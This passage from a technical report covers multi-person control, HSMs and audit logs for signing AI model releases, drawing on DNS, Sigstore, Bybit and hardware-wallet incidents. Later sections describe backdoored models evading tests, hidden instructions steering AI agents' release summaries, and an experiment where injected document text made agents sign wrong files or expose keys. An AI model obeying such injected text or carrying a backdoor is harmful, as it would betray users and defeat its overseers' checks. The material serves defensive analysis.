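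A signing ceremony for the DNS root key needs at least nine people: an administrator, two internal witnesses, a controller for each of the two safes, three crypto officers and a system administrator. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) gives a minimum of seven because it counts only the people needed to reach and activate the key, which leaves out the system administrator and one witness.

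A typical signing goes like this.

1. A month or two beforehand, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains, Verisign prepares a request, a file that lists the public keys to sign for the next quarter. PTI staff compute the file's hash and confirm it with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a phone call.
2. On the day, the administrator and an internal witness enter the ceremony room together and then the safe room, a cage that opens only from the ceremony room. Neither may be in there alone.
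3. The controllers open the two safes. To open each deposit box, the administrator turns the guard key and the crypto officer turns their own. The participants carry the HSM and the smartcards, all in tamper-evident bags, into the ceremony room.
4. The HSM reads three officers' cards, one at a time, and becomes active.
5. The administrator loads the request into the signing computer, which checks that whoever made it holds the private keys matching the public keys in it.
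6. The participants make sure that the request really came from Verisign. Either the computer traces it to the previous quarter's request, or a Verisign representative whom they know reads out its hash, in the room or over a loudspeaker phone.
7. The HSM signs the keys. The administrator copies the result to portable media and deactivates the HSM.
8. The participants seal the equipment and cards in new bags and lock them in the safes before anyone leaves.

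Outsiders can follow nearly all of this. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) invites the public to read the draft script and watch the live broadcast, and a few observers can attend in person. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the annotated script from the ceremony of 12 August 2026, footage from three audit cameras, and logs from the signing computer and the HSM. It also provides the signing computer's operating system and its SHA-256 hash, so anyone can examine the software.

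The rooms stay under surveillance between ceremonies. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025), PTI treats any entry not authorised in advance, or any loss of contact between a site and its monitoring system, as an intrusion.

Ceremonies often depart from the script. In *DNS Root Key Signing*, published by LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, a crypto officer describes the first ceremony without exceptions in their two years in the role. When something goes wrong, such as a safe that won't open, the administrator consults the internal witness and decides what to do, and PTI treats the event as an incident. This seems a sensible way to run a ceremony that relies on so much old-fashioned hardware, though an attacker on the staff would find an improvised step easier to exploit than a scripted one.

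### What the DNS ceremony protects against

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN of every officer's smartcard to 11223344 and publishes it, so the protection comes from where the cards are kept. Each officer takes home a key to a metal box, but never the card. Someone who stole three officers' keys would still have to get into the safe room, open the safe and find the guard key.

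This also means the outsiders' control is partly physical. The administrator, an internal witness and the two safe controllers can together reach the HSM and the deposit boxes, and PTI has a procedure for forcing a box open when an officer's key is unavailable. The cryptography would not stop those four from forcing three boxes open and using the cards, but the cameras, the monitoring company, the torn bags and the broken locks could expose them.

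ICANN estimates that the chance of finding a group able and willing to collude is below one in a million, if 5% of the people in these roles are dishonest. The figure is easy to check. With two administrators, two witnesses and two controllers for each safe, the chance that a given role includes at least one dishonest person is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The chance that at least three of seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Multiplying these gives

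0.0975⁴ × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00000034

or about one in three million. Without the crypto officers it would be about one in 11,000. The outsiders therefore improve the estimate by a factor of more than 250, provided that staff can't get round them unnoticed. As with any m-of-n calculation, it also assumes that people turn dishonest independently. A single employer's pressure on its own staff could reach four of the roles at once.

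The key can also be recovered from its backups, which PTI encrypts under a storage master key. IANA requires five of seven shares to rebuild the master key, and checks each year that every holder still has theirs. PTI therefore uses two of the arrangements described earlier: an approval rule enforced inside an HSM for daily use, and a split key for recovery. A higher threshold for recovery makes sense because PTI should hardly ever need it, and because a rebuilt master key would let someone decrypt the KSK outside the HSM.

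The three crypto officers activate the HSM before anyone checks the request, and they do not approve each signature. While the HSM is active, it will sign what the computer submits. At the August 2026 ceremony, four signing logs for alternative stages of that year's key change have start times within 16 minutes of each other, according to their file names. The officers must stay in the room while the HSM is active and can object if the administrator departs from the script, but what happens during that time depends on people paying attention.

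Approvers at least have a manageable amount to review. Each quarterly request contains nine sets of public keys, one for each period of about ten days, and the company that made the request can confirm its hash directly.

### Sigstore's five key holders

Many signed AI models depend on Sigstore, whose root has five keyholders and requires signatures from three of them. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source projects, described the plan for creating the root in *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021). The organisers chose five community members from different companies, industries and regions. Each was to create a key on a hardware token during a live stream, and all five were to sign the first root file.

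Sigstore's *root-signing* describes a root file that at least three of the five holders must sign separately, so no device contains a key that can authorise the file alone. In the DNS case, each HSM contains the whole KSK, so someone who defeated one device could sign without any crypto officer.

Sigstore's holders don't have to travel. Sigstore announces a signing event in a chat channel, and each holder reviews the proposed changes on GitHub, signs with their own token and submits the signature. This is much cheaper than flying people to a vault, and there is no safe room whose staff could bypass the holders. But each holder relies on their own computer. Someone who infected three of those computers, or made GitHub display false changes to three holders, might get enough signatures without stealing a token.

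Sigstore's five key holders also have more discretion than DNS crypto officers. Under Sigstore's *Our foundations of trust*, they are responsible for all policy changes, while the crypto officers only help carry out a procedure that PTI and ICANN control. A company that wants outsiders to hold its own root key should decide early whether they can refuse a change on its merits or only witness it. Letting them refuse provides a stronger check, but they may disagree with the company about things besides security.

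Both roots sign short files that an expert can read in full. The files that AI developers release are nothing like that.

### What AI developers say about their own rules

AI developers' public statements about multi-person control mostly concern access to model weights. In 2023 Anthropic recommended two-party control for frontier AI systems, under which nobody has standing access to critical production systems and anyone who needs access must ask a colleague for it, for a limited time. When Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among them. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that access to research storage containing weights requires approval by more than one person.

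These rules are meant to prevent model theft. They may do little to stop a false release, because the two attacks need different permissions. A thief has to read the genuine weights and copy them outside the company. Someone publishing a false model can use their own weights, but needs permission to write to the place where the company publishes files, or to get a signature. An engineer with no access to the weights might still be able to change the workflow that signs them.

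Google has described a control closer to a release rule, Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks programs before they run in its data centres. It can require that a second engineer reviewed the code and that Google's own build system produced the program. Those requirements would stop one engineer from quietly replacing the software that serves a model. The control applies to jobs on Google's machines, so it doesn't help a user who has downloaded a model file.

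None of these statements specifies how many people must approve the signature on a released model. They date from 2023 to 2025, and practice may have changed since. The March 2026 incident at OpenAI provides limited evidence about application signing. The automated workflow that ran the malicious Axios package could apparently load the signing certificate without anyone present, though a person may have approved each release at some other point.

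### Bybit: enough signers, wrong transaction

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion in Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, even though the exchange's quorum worked as designed. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Bybit kept the money in a multi-signature wallet, a program on Ethereum that releases funds only after enough of its owners have signed. The owners held their keys on separate hardware devices. They prepared and viewed transactions on a website run by Safe, the company that develops the wallet software.

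The attackers compromised the computer of a developer at Safe and used his access to change the website's code, without tampering with the keys or the wallet. The change took effect only for particular wallets, including Bybit's. When Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet, the website displayed that transfer but sent a different transaction to the signers' hardware devices. Enough signers approved this transaction for it to go through, although their devices showed technical data they could not readily interpret, a situation known as blind signing.

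The transaction they had signed changed the wallet itself. The wallet program takes its rules from a second program, and the transaction replaced that program's address with the address of one the attackers had written. From then on, the attackers could withdraw funds without any of the owners' signatures.

Bybit had several signers, keys and devices, but every signer relied on the same website to know what they were signing. More signers would have made no difference unless one of them had looked at the transaction some other way.

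### When one approver notices

An extra approver is useful only if they might notice something the others missed. Suppose, for illustration, that each approver has an independent 30% chance of spotting a false release. If three people have to approve and any refusal stops the process, the false release gets through with probability 0.7³, or about 34%.

Now suppose the organisation has a 3-of-5 rule and treats a refusal as an absence, so the person collecting approvals asks someone else. The false release gets through if at least three of the five approvers miss the problem. The chance of that is about 84%, which is higher than the 70% with a single approver.

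A 3-of-5 scheme is convenient because it allows signing when two people are away, but this also lets an attacker ignore two people who object. An organisation can easily fix this by recording refusals separately from absences and stopping the release until someone has investigated the objection. If all five approvers look at the same false screen, though, their 30% chances of detecting a bad release aren't independent and may all be close to zero.

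### Approving a file that nobody can read

A model release is harder to check than Bybit's transaction. An expert who decoded that transaction would have seen that it was not an ordinary transfer of funds. A file of model weights contains billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the model will follow a hidden instruction. The approver usually sees a name, a version number, a hash and a report that the tests passed.

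The hash only identifies the file. To approve a release for good reasons, an approver also has to believe that the hash belongs to the model the laboratory meant to release, that the model came from the intended data and code, and that somebody tested the same file. The evidence for all of this normally comes from the release pipeline, so an attacker who controls the pipeline can forge that evidence.

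| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approver computes the hash independently | A screen that shows the wrong hash; a file swapped after testing | Anything done before the first trusted hash |
| Separate display on the signing device | A false web page or infected laptop | A false release whose details look right |
| Independent rebuild | Changes made by the build system | Malicious source code or training data |
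| Signed evaluation record | A file that nobody tested; a forged test report | Behaviour that the tests did not trigger |

### Computing the hash and showing it elsewhere

Each approver can compute the release's hash on a machine outside the pipeline, using a tool obtained separately. Hashing a terabyte of weights at 500 megabytes a second takes about 33 minutes, which is tolerable when releases happen every few weeks.

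The approver needs an expected hash to compare the result with. If the file and the expected hash both come from the pipeline, a match shows only that the pipeline is consistent with itself. An expected hash from the people who trained or tested the model is much more useful, provided it arrives by a route the pipeline's administrators don't control. Verisign's representative may read the hash over a loudspeaker at a DNS ceremony, which meets this condition well.

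People also tend to compare only the beginning and end of a long hash. A SHA-256 hash usually appears as 64 characters, each with 16 possible values. If an approver checks only the first four and last four, an attacker has to match just those eight, which takes about 16⁸ (4.3 billion) attempts on average. The attacker can vary a comment in a small configuration file and recompute the hash of the manifest each time. At ten million attempts a second, this would take about seven minutes. Matching all 64 characters is infeasible, so it's safer for the approver's own software to compare the full hashes.

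A signing device with its own screen lets approvers check what they are signing without relying on a web page, as long as the screen shows something they can understand. Bybit's signers had devices with such screens. For a model, the device could read the manifest itself and show the model's name, version, number of files and hash, which the approver could compare with a note from the evaluation team. This would catch a substituted file, but not a model that somebody had altered before the evaluation team first hashed it.

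### Rebuilding the release

For ordinary software, approvers can check the pipeline's output directly if the build is reproducible. This means that anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Two approvers can build the release on separate machines and compare hashes, so neither has to trust the official build system.

Comparing the release with a clean rebuild would have exposed some well-known attacks. In the SolarWinds case, the intruders swapped in malicious source code only while the build machine was compiling, so a clean rebuild would have produced a different file. LiteLLM's attacker pointed the release pipeline at a lookalike repository, so a rebuild from the genuine one would not have matched. The comparison would not have exposed the false version of dforge-mcp, which came from a commit that the attacker had added to the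 project's real repository. Anyone who rebuilt it from that commit would have got the same malicious package.

A training run is much harder to reproduce, partly because computers round numbers during calculations, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split sums among thousands of small units that may finish in a different order each time. Training feeds each result into the next step, so tiny differences grow.

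Developers can force a fixed order of operations, which slows training somewhat, but to repeat the training run an outsider would also need the same types of processor, the same software versions and all the training data. Cost is the larger obstacle, because repeating a frontier training run takes about as much computing power as the original, and no laboratory is likely to pay twice to approve a release.

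A less compute-intensive option is to repeat only samples of the training run. The laboratory saves the model's state periodically during training, and a checker replays a few randomly chosen intervals between saves to see whether each one leads to the next saved state. This is more likely to catch widespread changes than a small one. If an attacker altered one interval out of 1,000 and the checker replays 20, the chance of replaying the altered one is 2%. Unless the replay is exact, the checker also has to tolerate rounding differences, and Liu and Tsai showed in their work on quantised files how an attacker can hide changes within that kind of tolerance.

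If someone had poisoned the training data with examples that teach the model to misbehave after a particular phrase, even a perfect replay of the training run would produce a model that misbehaves in the same way.

Reproducible builds are more promising for the last part of the pipeline. After training, the developer converts the final saved weights to the release format, may quantise them, and adds the tokenizer, configuration and chat template. These steps take hours at most, and a developer that controls its tools can make them exactly repeatable, as Liu and Tsai did for most of the quantised files they tried. Two approvers who each rebuild the release from the final saved weights would catch tampering at any of these steps. This is probably the best use of reproducible builds for models today, and it means the approvers have to trust only the training itself.

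### Signed evaluation records

An evaluator outside the pipeline can also test the model. The evaluator computes the hash of the files it received, runs its tests on those files, and signs an evaluation record that gives the hash, the tests, the results and the date. The approvers then check that the hash in the record matches the hash of the release. An attacker who controls the pipeline can't produce such a record without the evaluator's key, and a record for a different file won't match the release.

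The value of an evaluator's signature depends on what the evaluator tested and where its key is kept. If the evaluator tested the model through the developer's online service, it never saw the files and can't truthfully sign their hash. If the developer quantised the model after testing, the hashes will differ and somebody has to test the new version. If the evaluator's key is on the same network as the release key, one intruder may be able to use both.

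The record is also only as good as the tests. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase will pass any test that doesn't contain the phrase. A three-word phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10¹² possibilities, so a million random guesses would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Evaluators have better ways to look for backdoors than guessing, but a clean result is still weak evidence that the model has no backdoor designed to escape their tests. It is stronger evidence that there was no cruder attack, such as replacing the model with a different one, because that would probably change the scores.

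### Approvals that involve AI agents

Developers increasingly let AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions on its own, prepare code changes and releases. An agent that prepares a release often writes the summary that the approvers read. Much like Bybit's signers, the approvers then see the release through a single intermediary. An attacker who hides text in a file the agent reads may be able to make it leave something out of the summary, without breaking into the agent itself.

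If approvers rely only on the agent's summary, their approval shows little more than that the summary was convincing. Their approval is more informative if they also check evidence the agent cannot alter, such as the evaluator's signed record and a hash they computed themselves.

An agent acting as an approver can read every line of a large code change at any hour, and it won't approve a request because it is tired. But three agents that run on the same model provide little more protection than one. A hidden instruction that fools one will probably fool the others, and whoever controls the model or the account it runs under controls all three votes. In terms of the earlier calculations, nearly all the risk comes from a shared cause.

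Agents from different developers would be more independent, though they may have learned from similar data and so could share some weaknesses. It would be especially odd to count the approval of a model that is part of the release, or of an earlier version from the same training pipeline, because any fault in training might also affect its judgement.

If an AI agent approves a release using an engineer's login, the approval system records the engineer's name even if the engineer reviewed nothing. Two engineers who both delegate to agents could therefore satisfy a two-person rule without either knowing about the release. An organisation can avoid this by giving agents their own identities and not counting their approvals.

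For a root key, it is probably safest to let agents refuse a signing but not approve one. An agent that finds a mismatched hash or an unexplained file can stop the signing until a person investigates. If an attacker deceives the agent, the required number of people must still approve. An attacker could also provoke false refusals to delay an urgent security fix, so people need a way to overrule the agent. Overruling it should require as many people as signing does.

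## What a hardware security module protects

The organisation has to keep the signing key safe between signings as well as when it is used. A key in an ordinary file can leak through a backup, a source-code repository or malware, and nobody may notice because the original is still there. A hardware security module (HSM) reduces this risk by storing the key and producing the approved signatures itself, so the computers around it receive signatures but not the key.

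An HSM makes a key hard to copy, but it does not verify that a signing request is legitimate. Anyone who reaches the device with valid credentials can use it to sign a false release.

### How the device handles a key

An HSM generates keys from its own random numbers, usually by using a built-in algorithm to turn electrical noise into evenly distributed bits. It keeps the private key in protected memory, which many models erase if someone opens the case. Some models instead store keys outside the device, encrypted with a master key that stays inside. When creating a key, the owner can mark it as non-exportable or restrict it to signing.

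Most HSMs offer a standard software interface called PKCS#11. A typical signing goes like this.

1. The signing program logs in and opens a session.
2. It asks for a key by its label and receives a handle, a number that refers to the key.
3. It computes the hash of the release and sends it to the device with the handle.
4. The device checks that this session may use the key, computes the signature and returns it.

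*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) points out that the handle a signing program uses to refer to the key contains no part of the key and doesn't work outside the session. Someone who copies the program's memory therefore doesn't get the key, though they may get the program's password. The device usually receives only a hash of the release, so it can't check whether the release is genuine or malware.

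An HSM can fail, so a root key needs a backup. The owner can clone the key into a second HSM, usually from the same manufacturer, or export it encrypted under another key. PTI, which manages the DNS root key, splits the encryption key into shares held by seven people. Anyone who obtains the encrypted copy and enough shares can use the signing key elsewhere, so the backup needs as much protection as the HSM.

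### Operators and quorums

HSMs separate administrators, who create accounts, set rules and install firmware, from operators, who use the keys. People often log in with a smartcard and a PIN. An automated signing program usually logs in with a password or certificate stored on the server where it runs, so the credential for using a protected key may be in an ordinary file outside the HSM.

Suppose an organisation requires three of five people to approve the use of a root key. If the HSM enforces the rule, it checks for three smartcards before it uses the key. An intruder who controls every computer on the network still doesn't have the cards. If workflow software enforces the rule, the software counts the approvals and then logs in to the HSM with a single account. The HSM receives the same valid login whether or not anyone has approved, so anyone who steals that account's credentials can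 skip the approvals.

When an HSM requires a quorum, the quorum often authorises a session instead of a particular file, as at the DNS root key ceremonies. In a stricter design, each approver signs the hash of the release with their own key, and the HSM checks those signatures before it uses the root key. Some HSMs can run custom code to do this, but mistakes in that code could create new vulnerabilities. The owner also has to check who can change the quorum rule, because an administrator who can lower the threshold without anyone else's approval can effectively sign alone.

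### Cloud key services, TPMs and hardware tokens

Several other products keep keys away from ordinary software. They differ mainly in who controls the hardware and how someone gets permission to use the key.

| Product | Where the key is | What usually authorises a signature | Suitable use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dedicated HSM | A device reserved for one owner | Smartcards, or a login on the signing server | Root and intermediate keys |
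| Cloud key service | A provider's systems, shared by many customers | Permissions in the customer's cloud account | Release keys in automated pipelines |
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | A chip in one computer | Software on that computer, sometimes with a password | Proving which computer is which |
| Hardware token | A USB device or smartcard that a person carries | A PIN, often with a touch | One approver's key |

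A cloud key service doesn't always use an HSM. Some providers offer cheaper keys protected only by software, so a customer who wants an HSM has to choose that option. An administrator of the cloud account can usually grant themselves permission to sign, so the key's protection also depends on the account's login system.

*Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026), a study of security chips in cars, describes TPMs as strong at key storage but relatively slow. Sambrook and Sovio likewise found that an RSA signature took about 341 milliseconds on their TPM, compared with about 1 millisecond on a program that imitates an HSM. When 20 agents shared the TPM, 67 of 100 requests failed because the signing sessions ran out while the requests waited. This slowness would hardly matter for a key that signs a few releases a day.

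A token's PIN and touch confirm that someone is present, but not that they know what they are signing.

### Security levels and the hardware rule

FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. These are the main differences for a hardware device.

| Level | Physical protection | Operator authentication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | Not required |
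| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | By role |
| 3 | Detection of opened covers, followed by erasure of unprotected keys | By individual identity |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | By individual identity, with more than one factor |

Tamper-evident seals help only if someone inspects them. FIPS 140 Level 3 is the usual choice for certificate authorities' keys. A module's FIPS 140 certificate applies to particular hardware and firmware versions, so an owner who installs an urgent security fix may temporarily run an uncertified version. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving the remaining certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list. US agencies can keep those devices in existing systems but need devices with newer certificates for new systems.

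The CA/Browser Forum's rules have required hardware protection for all publicly trusted code-signing keys since 1 June 2023. The publisher must generate and keep the private key in a device certified to at least FIPS 140 Level 2, or to a comparable level under Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme. A suitable cloud key service or signing service also qualifies. Certificates issued before the rule could last up to 39 months, so the last of them should have expired by the end of August 2026. Since 1 March 2026, new certificates can last no more than 460 days.

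The rule covers certificates that public certificate authorities issue to software publishers, but not Apple's developer certificates, Android developers' self-certified keys, or the bare keys that some developers use to sign models. A developer can still keep these keys and certificates in a source-code repository, which is where an intruder at OpenAI found signing certificates.

### Six hours on a build server

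Suppose an intruder controls an AI laboratory's build server from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. The server can use a hardware security module (HSM) to sign with the release key. The intermediate and root keys are stored offline in another device.

The intruder can't copy the release key but can send the HSM as many hashes to sign as its rules allow. Even at the TPM's 341 milliseconds per signature, the intruder could get about 63,000 signatures in six hours. The intruder could sign an altered chat application, a false model, or an update with a version number the laboratory hasn't reached yet. The files don't have to be on the build server, because the intruder can compute their hashes elsewhere. The intruder can then publish the signed files months later.

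| What the intruder gained | What happens after 8 a.m. |
| --- | --- |
| Ability to request new signatures | Ends, provided that the laboratory also replaces any login the intruder copied |
| Signatures on files already released | Continue to pass users' checks |
| Signatures on files held back | Pass when the intruder publishes the files |
| Timestamps on the false signatures | Can keep them acceptable after the release key's certificate expires |

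If the release key had been in a file, the intruder could have copied it in the first minute and signed new files for as long as verifiers accepted the key. The HSM limits when the intruder can make false signatures, but not how long those signatures remain valid. If the HSM also kept a record that the intruder couldn't alter, the laboratory could find out how many signatures to look for.

If the server had also been able to use the root key, the intruder could have kept signing after 8 a.m. by requesting a single certificate.

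### AI agents that can ask for signatures

An AI agent with permission to use an HSM creates a similar risk, even if nobody has broken into its computer. Sambrook and Sovio, researchers at Huawei, tested whether hidden instructions in a document could make an agent sign the wrong file.

Sambrook and Sovio gave agents tasks such as reading a contract and signing it. Three of the attacks' four goals were to get a signature on a file the user had not asked to have signed, and the fourth was to make the agent reveal a private key. Three language models each attempted 12 combinations of task and attack, four times without protection and four times with it, for 144 trials in each condition. The agents were told to follow all instructions so that the results would depend on the protection rather than the models' caution.

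Without protection, 26 of the 144 attacks (18.1%) succeeded across two set-ups. In 108 trials, the agent could sign through a keystore, and 18 attacks obtained a false signature. In the other 36, the private key was in an ordinary file, and eight attacks obtained it. The 18 false signatures are evidence that keeping a key in a keystore doesn't stop misuse.

With protection, none of the 144 attacks succeeded. The operator registered the SHA-256 hash of the document the agent was supposed to sign before the agent read anything from outside. Software in front of the keystore then refused to sign anything with a different hash. The key-theft attacks failed because there was no key file to read. The agents completed all ten legitimate tasks they attempted under protection.

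The zero follows directly from comparing hashes, so it would probably hold for other models. The 18.1% is less general. Sambrook and Sovio left out a fourth model because it mostly ignored the hidden instructions; only one attack in 48 succeeded. Including it would have lowered the figure to about 14%.

The operator often can't register a hash in advance because the file doesn't exist yet. Sambrook and Sovio tested two alternatives with two of the models. The attacks in these tests used false descriptions of the agent's tools, so the success rates aren't comparable with those above.

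| Protection when no hash was registered | False signatures without it | False signatures with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request waits for a person's approval | 56 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Language-model filter; the false file has an unrelated name | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Language-model filter; the false file has a plausible name | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |

The filter was a second language model that compared each request with the user's original instruction. It received the file's name, size and part of its hash, but not its contents. When the false file's name resembled a newer version of the expected contract, the filter blocked none of the 60 attacks. It also gave no measurable protection when the user's instruction didn't name a file.

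The table shows a perfect result for human approval because every request timed out with no person involved, and the system counted each timeout as a refusal. The test therefore shows that the software stopped and waited for approval, but it didn't measure whether a busy engineer would have noticed the wrong file. The attack trials also used the software imitation of an HSM, which lacks the tamper resistance of real hardware. That matters little for the signing results, because the checks happened before a request reached the keystore.

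A release pipeline has the same difficulty with registering hashes, since the hash of a release doesn't exist until the build finishes. Two approvers can rebuild the release independently and, if their hashes match, register that hash before the build server is allowed to request a signature. The server must also have no other access to the key. Sambrook and Sovio warn that if the agent can run ordinary signing tools that use the same key, it can bypass every check.

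### Flawed firmware and predictable keys

An HSM is a small computer, and its firmware can contain the same kinds of mistakes as other software. In 2019 Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana, researchers at the hardware-wallet company Ledger, reported flaws in another manufacturer's HSM that let someone without a login extract every key and install altered firmware. The manufacturer issued a fix.

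Firmware can also protect a key but still allow its misuse. In August 2026 Ledger fixed a flaw in its Ethereum application. Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Hardware Wallet Firm Ledger Addresses Ethereum App Signing Flaw* (2026) says the private keys were never at risk of extraction. The update prevents one signing session from replacing another and stops mismatched approvals, which suggests the device could have applied a user's approval to a different transaction. By late August there were no confirmed losses.

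Firmware updates can repair such flaws, but attackers can also target the update mechanism. Medam and Bruce describe a common trade-off in car chips, where a permanent part checks the signature on an updateable part and refuses older versions. The owner then depends on the manufacturer's signing key. Someone who controlled that key might be able to install false firmware on every device of that model.

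A mistake in generating random numbers is harder to repair, because it affects keys that already exist. Coldcard, a Bitcoin hardware wallet made by Coinkite, had such a mistake from March 2021. According to Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026), the firmware created wallets with a general-purpose software generator instead of the chip's hardware generator. Coinkite estimates that this left about 40 bits of uncertainty in older models and 72 in newer ones, instead of the intended 128. Forty bits gives about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a computer testing a million a second could try them all in 13 days.

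On 30 July 2026 someone emptied 1,196 Bitcoin addresses in 41 minutes, taking about $70.2 million. The Hacker News' *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Flaw Linked to $70 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) reports that Galaxy Research linked the theft to the Coldcard flaw, though nobody has publicly reconstructed a victim's key to prove it. Fortune (2026) reports losses of $100 million or more.

The firmware contained both the proper generator and the weak one, under the same function name. Coinkite says reviewers checked that the proper one was present but did not trace which generator the wallet-creation code used. Block, a payments company that analysed the code, found that the built-in health check looked for repeated consecutive outputs, a test that a predictable generator normally passes. Coinkite had asked a leading AI model to review the code a few weeks earlier, and it missed the bug.

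Installing the corrected firmware doesn't strengthen an old key, so Coldcard's users had to create new keys and move their money. The owner of a similarly weak root key would have to replace it in every verifier.

Certified equipment is less likely to have such an obvious fault, but certification doesn't rule it out. In 2017 researchers found that chips from Infineon, some of them certified, had been generating weak RSA keys for years. Good hardware also doesn't prevent mistakes in the surrounding procedure, such as eMudhra's choice of the wrong set of keys.

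### Tampering before delivery

In October 2026 thieves stole from Ledger customers without breaking the wallet's secure chip. During setup, a Ledger wallet displays a 24-word recovery phrase as a backup, and anyone who has the phrase can rebuild the keys. The Block's *Ledger expands hardware hack investigation to Germany, UAE as new cases emerge* (2026) reports that Ledger found attackers had acquired genuine devices, added parts that transmitted the phrase, and put them back on sale through resellers.

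Mark Karpelès, former head of the Mt. Gox cryptocurrency exchange, says he found such a device in Malaysia. His photographs, described in Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026), appear to show a small circuit board under the screen. He says the board had a mobile-network chip and recorded the phrase as the screen displayed it. His device arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed Ledger's authenticity check. According to Tom's Hardware's *After a $93 million crypto hardware-wallet supply chain attack*, the check missed the implant because the board was outside the chip that runs Ledger's firmware.

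The thieves emptied hundreds of wallets on 9 October. Ledger initially traced every confirmed case to CryptoBilis, an authorised reseller in Southeast Asia. By 18 November it was also investigating devices in Berlin and Dubai. Bitquery, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, estimated the losses at about $102 million from 335 wallets in Southeast Asia and $1.68 million from 16 wallets in Berlin and Dubai. Ledger has not confirmed these figures, and says it knows of no confirmed case involving a device from its own website.

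An HSM for a root key doesn't normally display a readable copy of the key, so this attack would fail. But operators may use a separate keypad and card reader to activate the HSM or restore its backup, and an altered reader could record PINs or shares. Checking that the HSM's chip is authentic would not reveal the altered reader. The Ledger case also gives operators less reason to trust intact packaging. Buying directly from the manufacturer, keeping a record of everyone who handles the equipment and inspecting it before the key ceremony would help, though none of these can rule out tampering.

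### Dependence on one manufacturer, and why HSMs are still worthwhile

According to The Hacker News, requiring several signatures helped against the Coldcard flaw only if at least some of the required devices were unaffected. Using devices from two manufacturers reduces the risk to a multi-person rule, provided that the manufacturers don't buy the same chip from a third company. It doesn't help if the owner clones one key into both makes of device, because a flaw in either could then expose the key.

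Relying on a single manufacturer also makes it harder to change supplier. If the manufacturer's backups load only into its own devices and the owner has marked the key as non-exportable, the owner may have to replace the root key to switch.

Despite these problems, a root key is safer in an HSM than in a file. Malware that collects files and passwords is common, and some of it runs automatically, while extracting a key from a well-maintained HSM usually takes an unknown flaw, physical access or a dishonest administrator. HSMs are probably also at less risk than the hardware wallets that were robbed, since wallets pass through consumer resellers and show their owners a readable backup. But stolen cryptocurrency is quickly noticed, whereas someone who extracted a root key could wait years before using it.

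A hardware-backed cloud key service is probably enough to prevent copying of a release key that an automated pipeline uses every day. The service can cost only a few dollars a month, and the laboratory should spend any further money on checking signing requests rather than on a more tamper-resistant device. A root key justifies dedicated, offline HSMs with a quorum. Where verifiers can count separate signatures, the approvers should generate their keys on devices from different manufacturers, even though staff must learn more than one set of procedures.

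## Keeping an audit record that an attacker cannot rewrite

Multi-person approval and HSMs make a false signature harder to get. If an attacker gets one anyway, the owner needs a reliable record to find out what the attacker signed, and the attacker has a strong motive to alter that record. The attacker who compromised LiteLLM deleted the records of malicious workflow runs within minutes.

A record has audit integrity if nobody can alter its entries on who signed what and when, or show different versions to different people, without leaving evidence. Such a record can still be incomplete, because some signatures may never have been recorded.

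### Resisting change and revealing it

A signing record needs to be hard to change, and any changes need to be detectable. An organisation can make the record hard to change by keeping it on a server with separate administrators, or in storage that accepts new data but refuses deletions. This works until an attacker controls the storage. The organisation can also make changes detectable to anyone who kept a short fingerprint of the earlier record. That works even against the storage's administrator, but it doesn't restore deleted entries.

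The simplest way to make changes detectable is a hash chain, in which each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Suppose the record lists eight releases and an attacker alters entry 3. This changes h₃, and therefore every hash up to h₈. An outsider who wrote down h₈ beforehand will see that it no longer matches. But the attacker can recompute the whole chain in a fraction of a second, so a chain gives no protection if the attacker controls every copy of the last hash.

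A hash chain is also inefficient for checking a single release. To confirm that entry 3 belongs to the chain, a user needs h₂ and everything recorded after entry 3. In a log with a million entries, a user could have to download tens of megabytes to check one file.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree solves this problem by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash remains. With eight entries, the tree has four levels:

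| Level | Hashes |
| --- | --- |
| Top | h₁₋₈ |
| Groups of four | h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈ |
| Pairs | h₁₋₂, h₃₋₄, h₅₋₆, h₇₋₈ |
| Single entries | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄, h₅, h₆, h₇, h₈ |

Engineers usually call the top hash the Merkle root, which is unrelated to a root key. The log's operator signs the top hash together with the number of entries, and this signed summary is called a checkpoint.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 3, the log supplies three hashes: h₄, h₁₋₂ and h₅₋₈. The verifier computes h₃ from the release itself, then combines it with these hashes to compute the root of the tree.

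1. It hashes h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₋₄.
2. It hashes h₁₋₂ with h₃₋₄ to get h₁₋₄.
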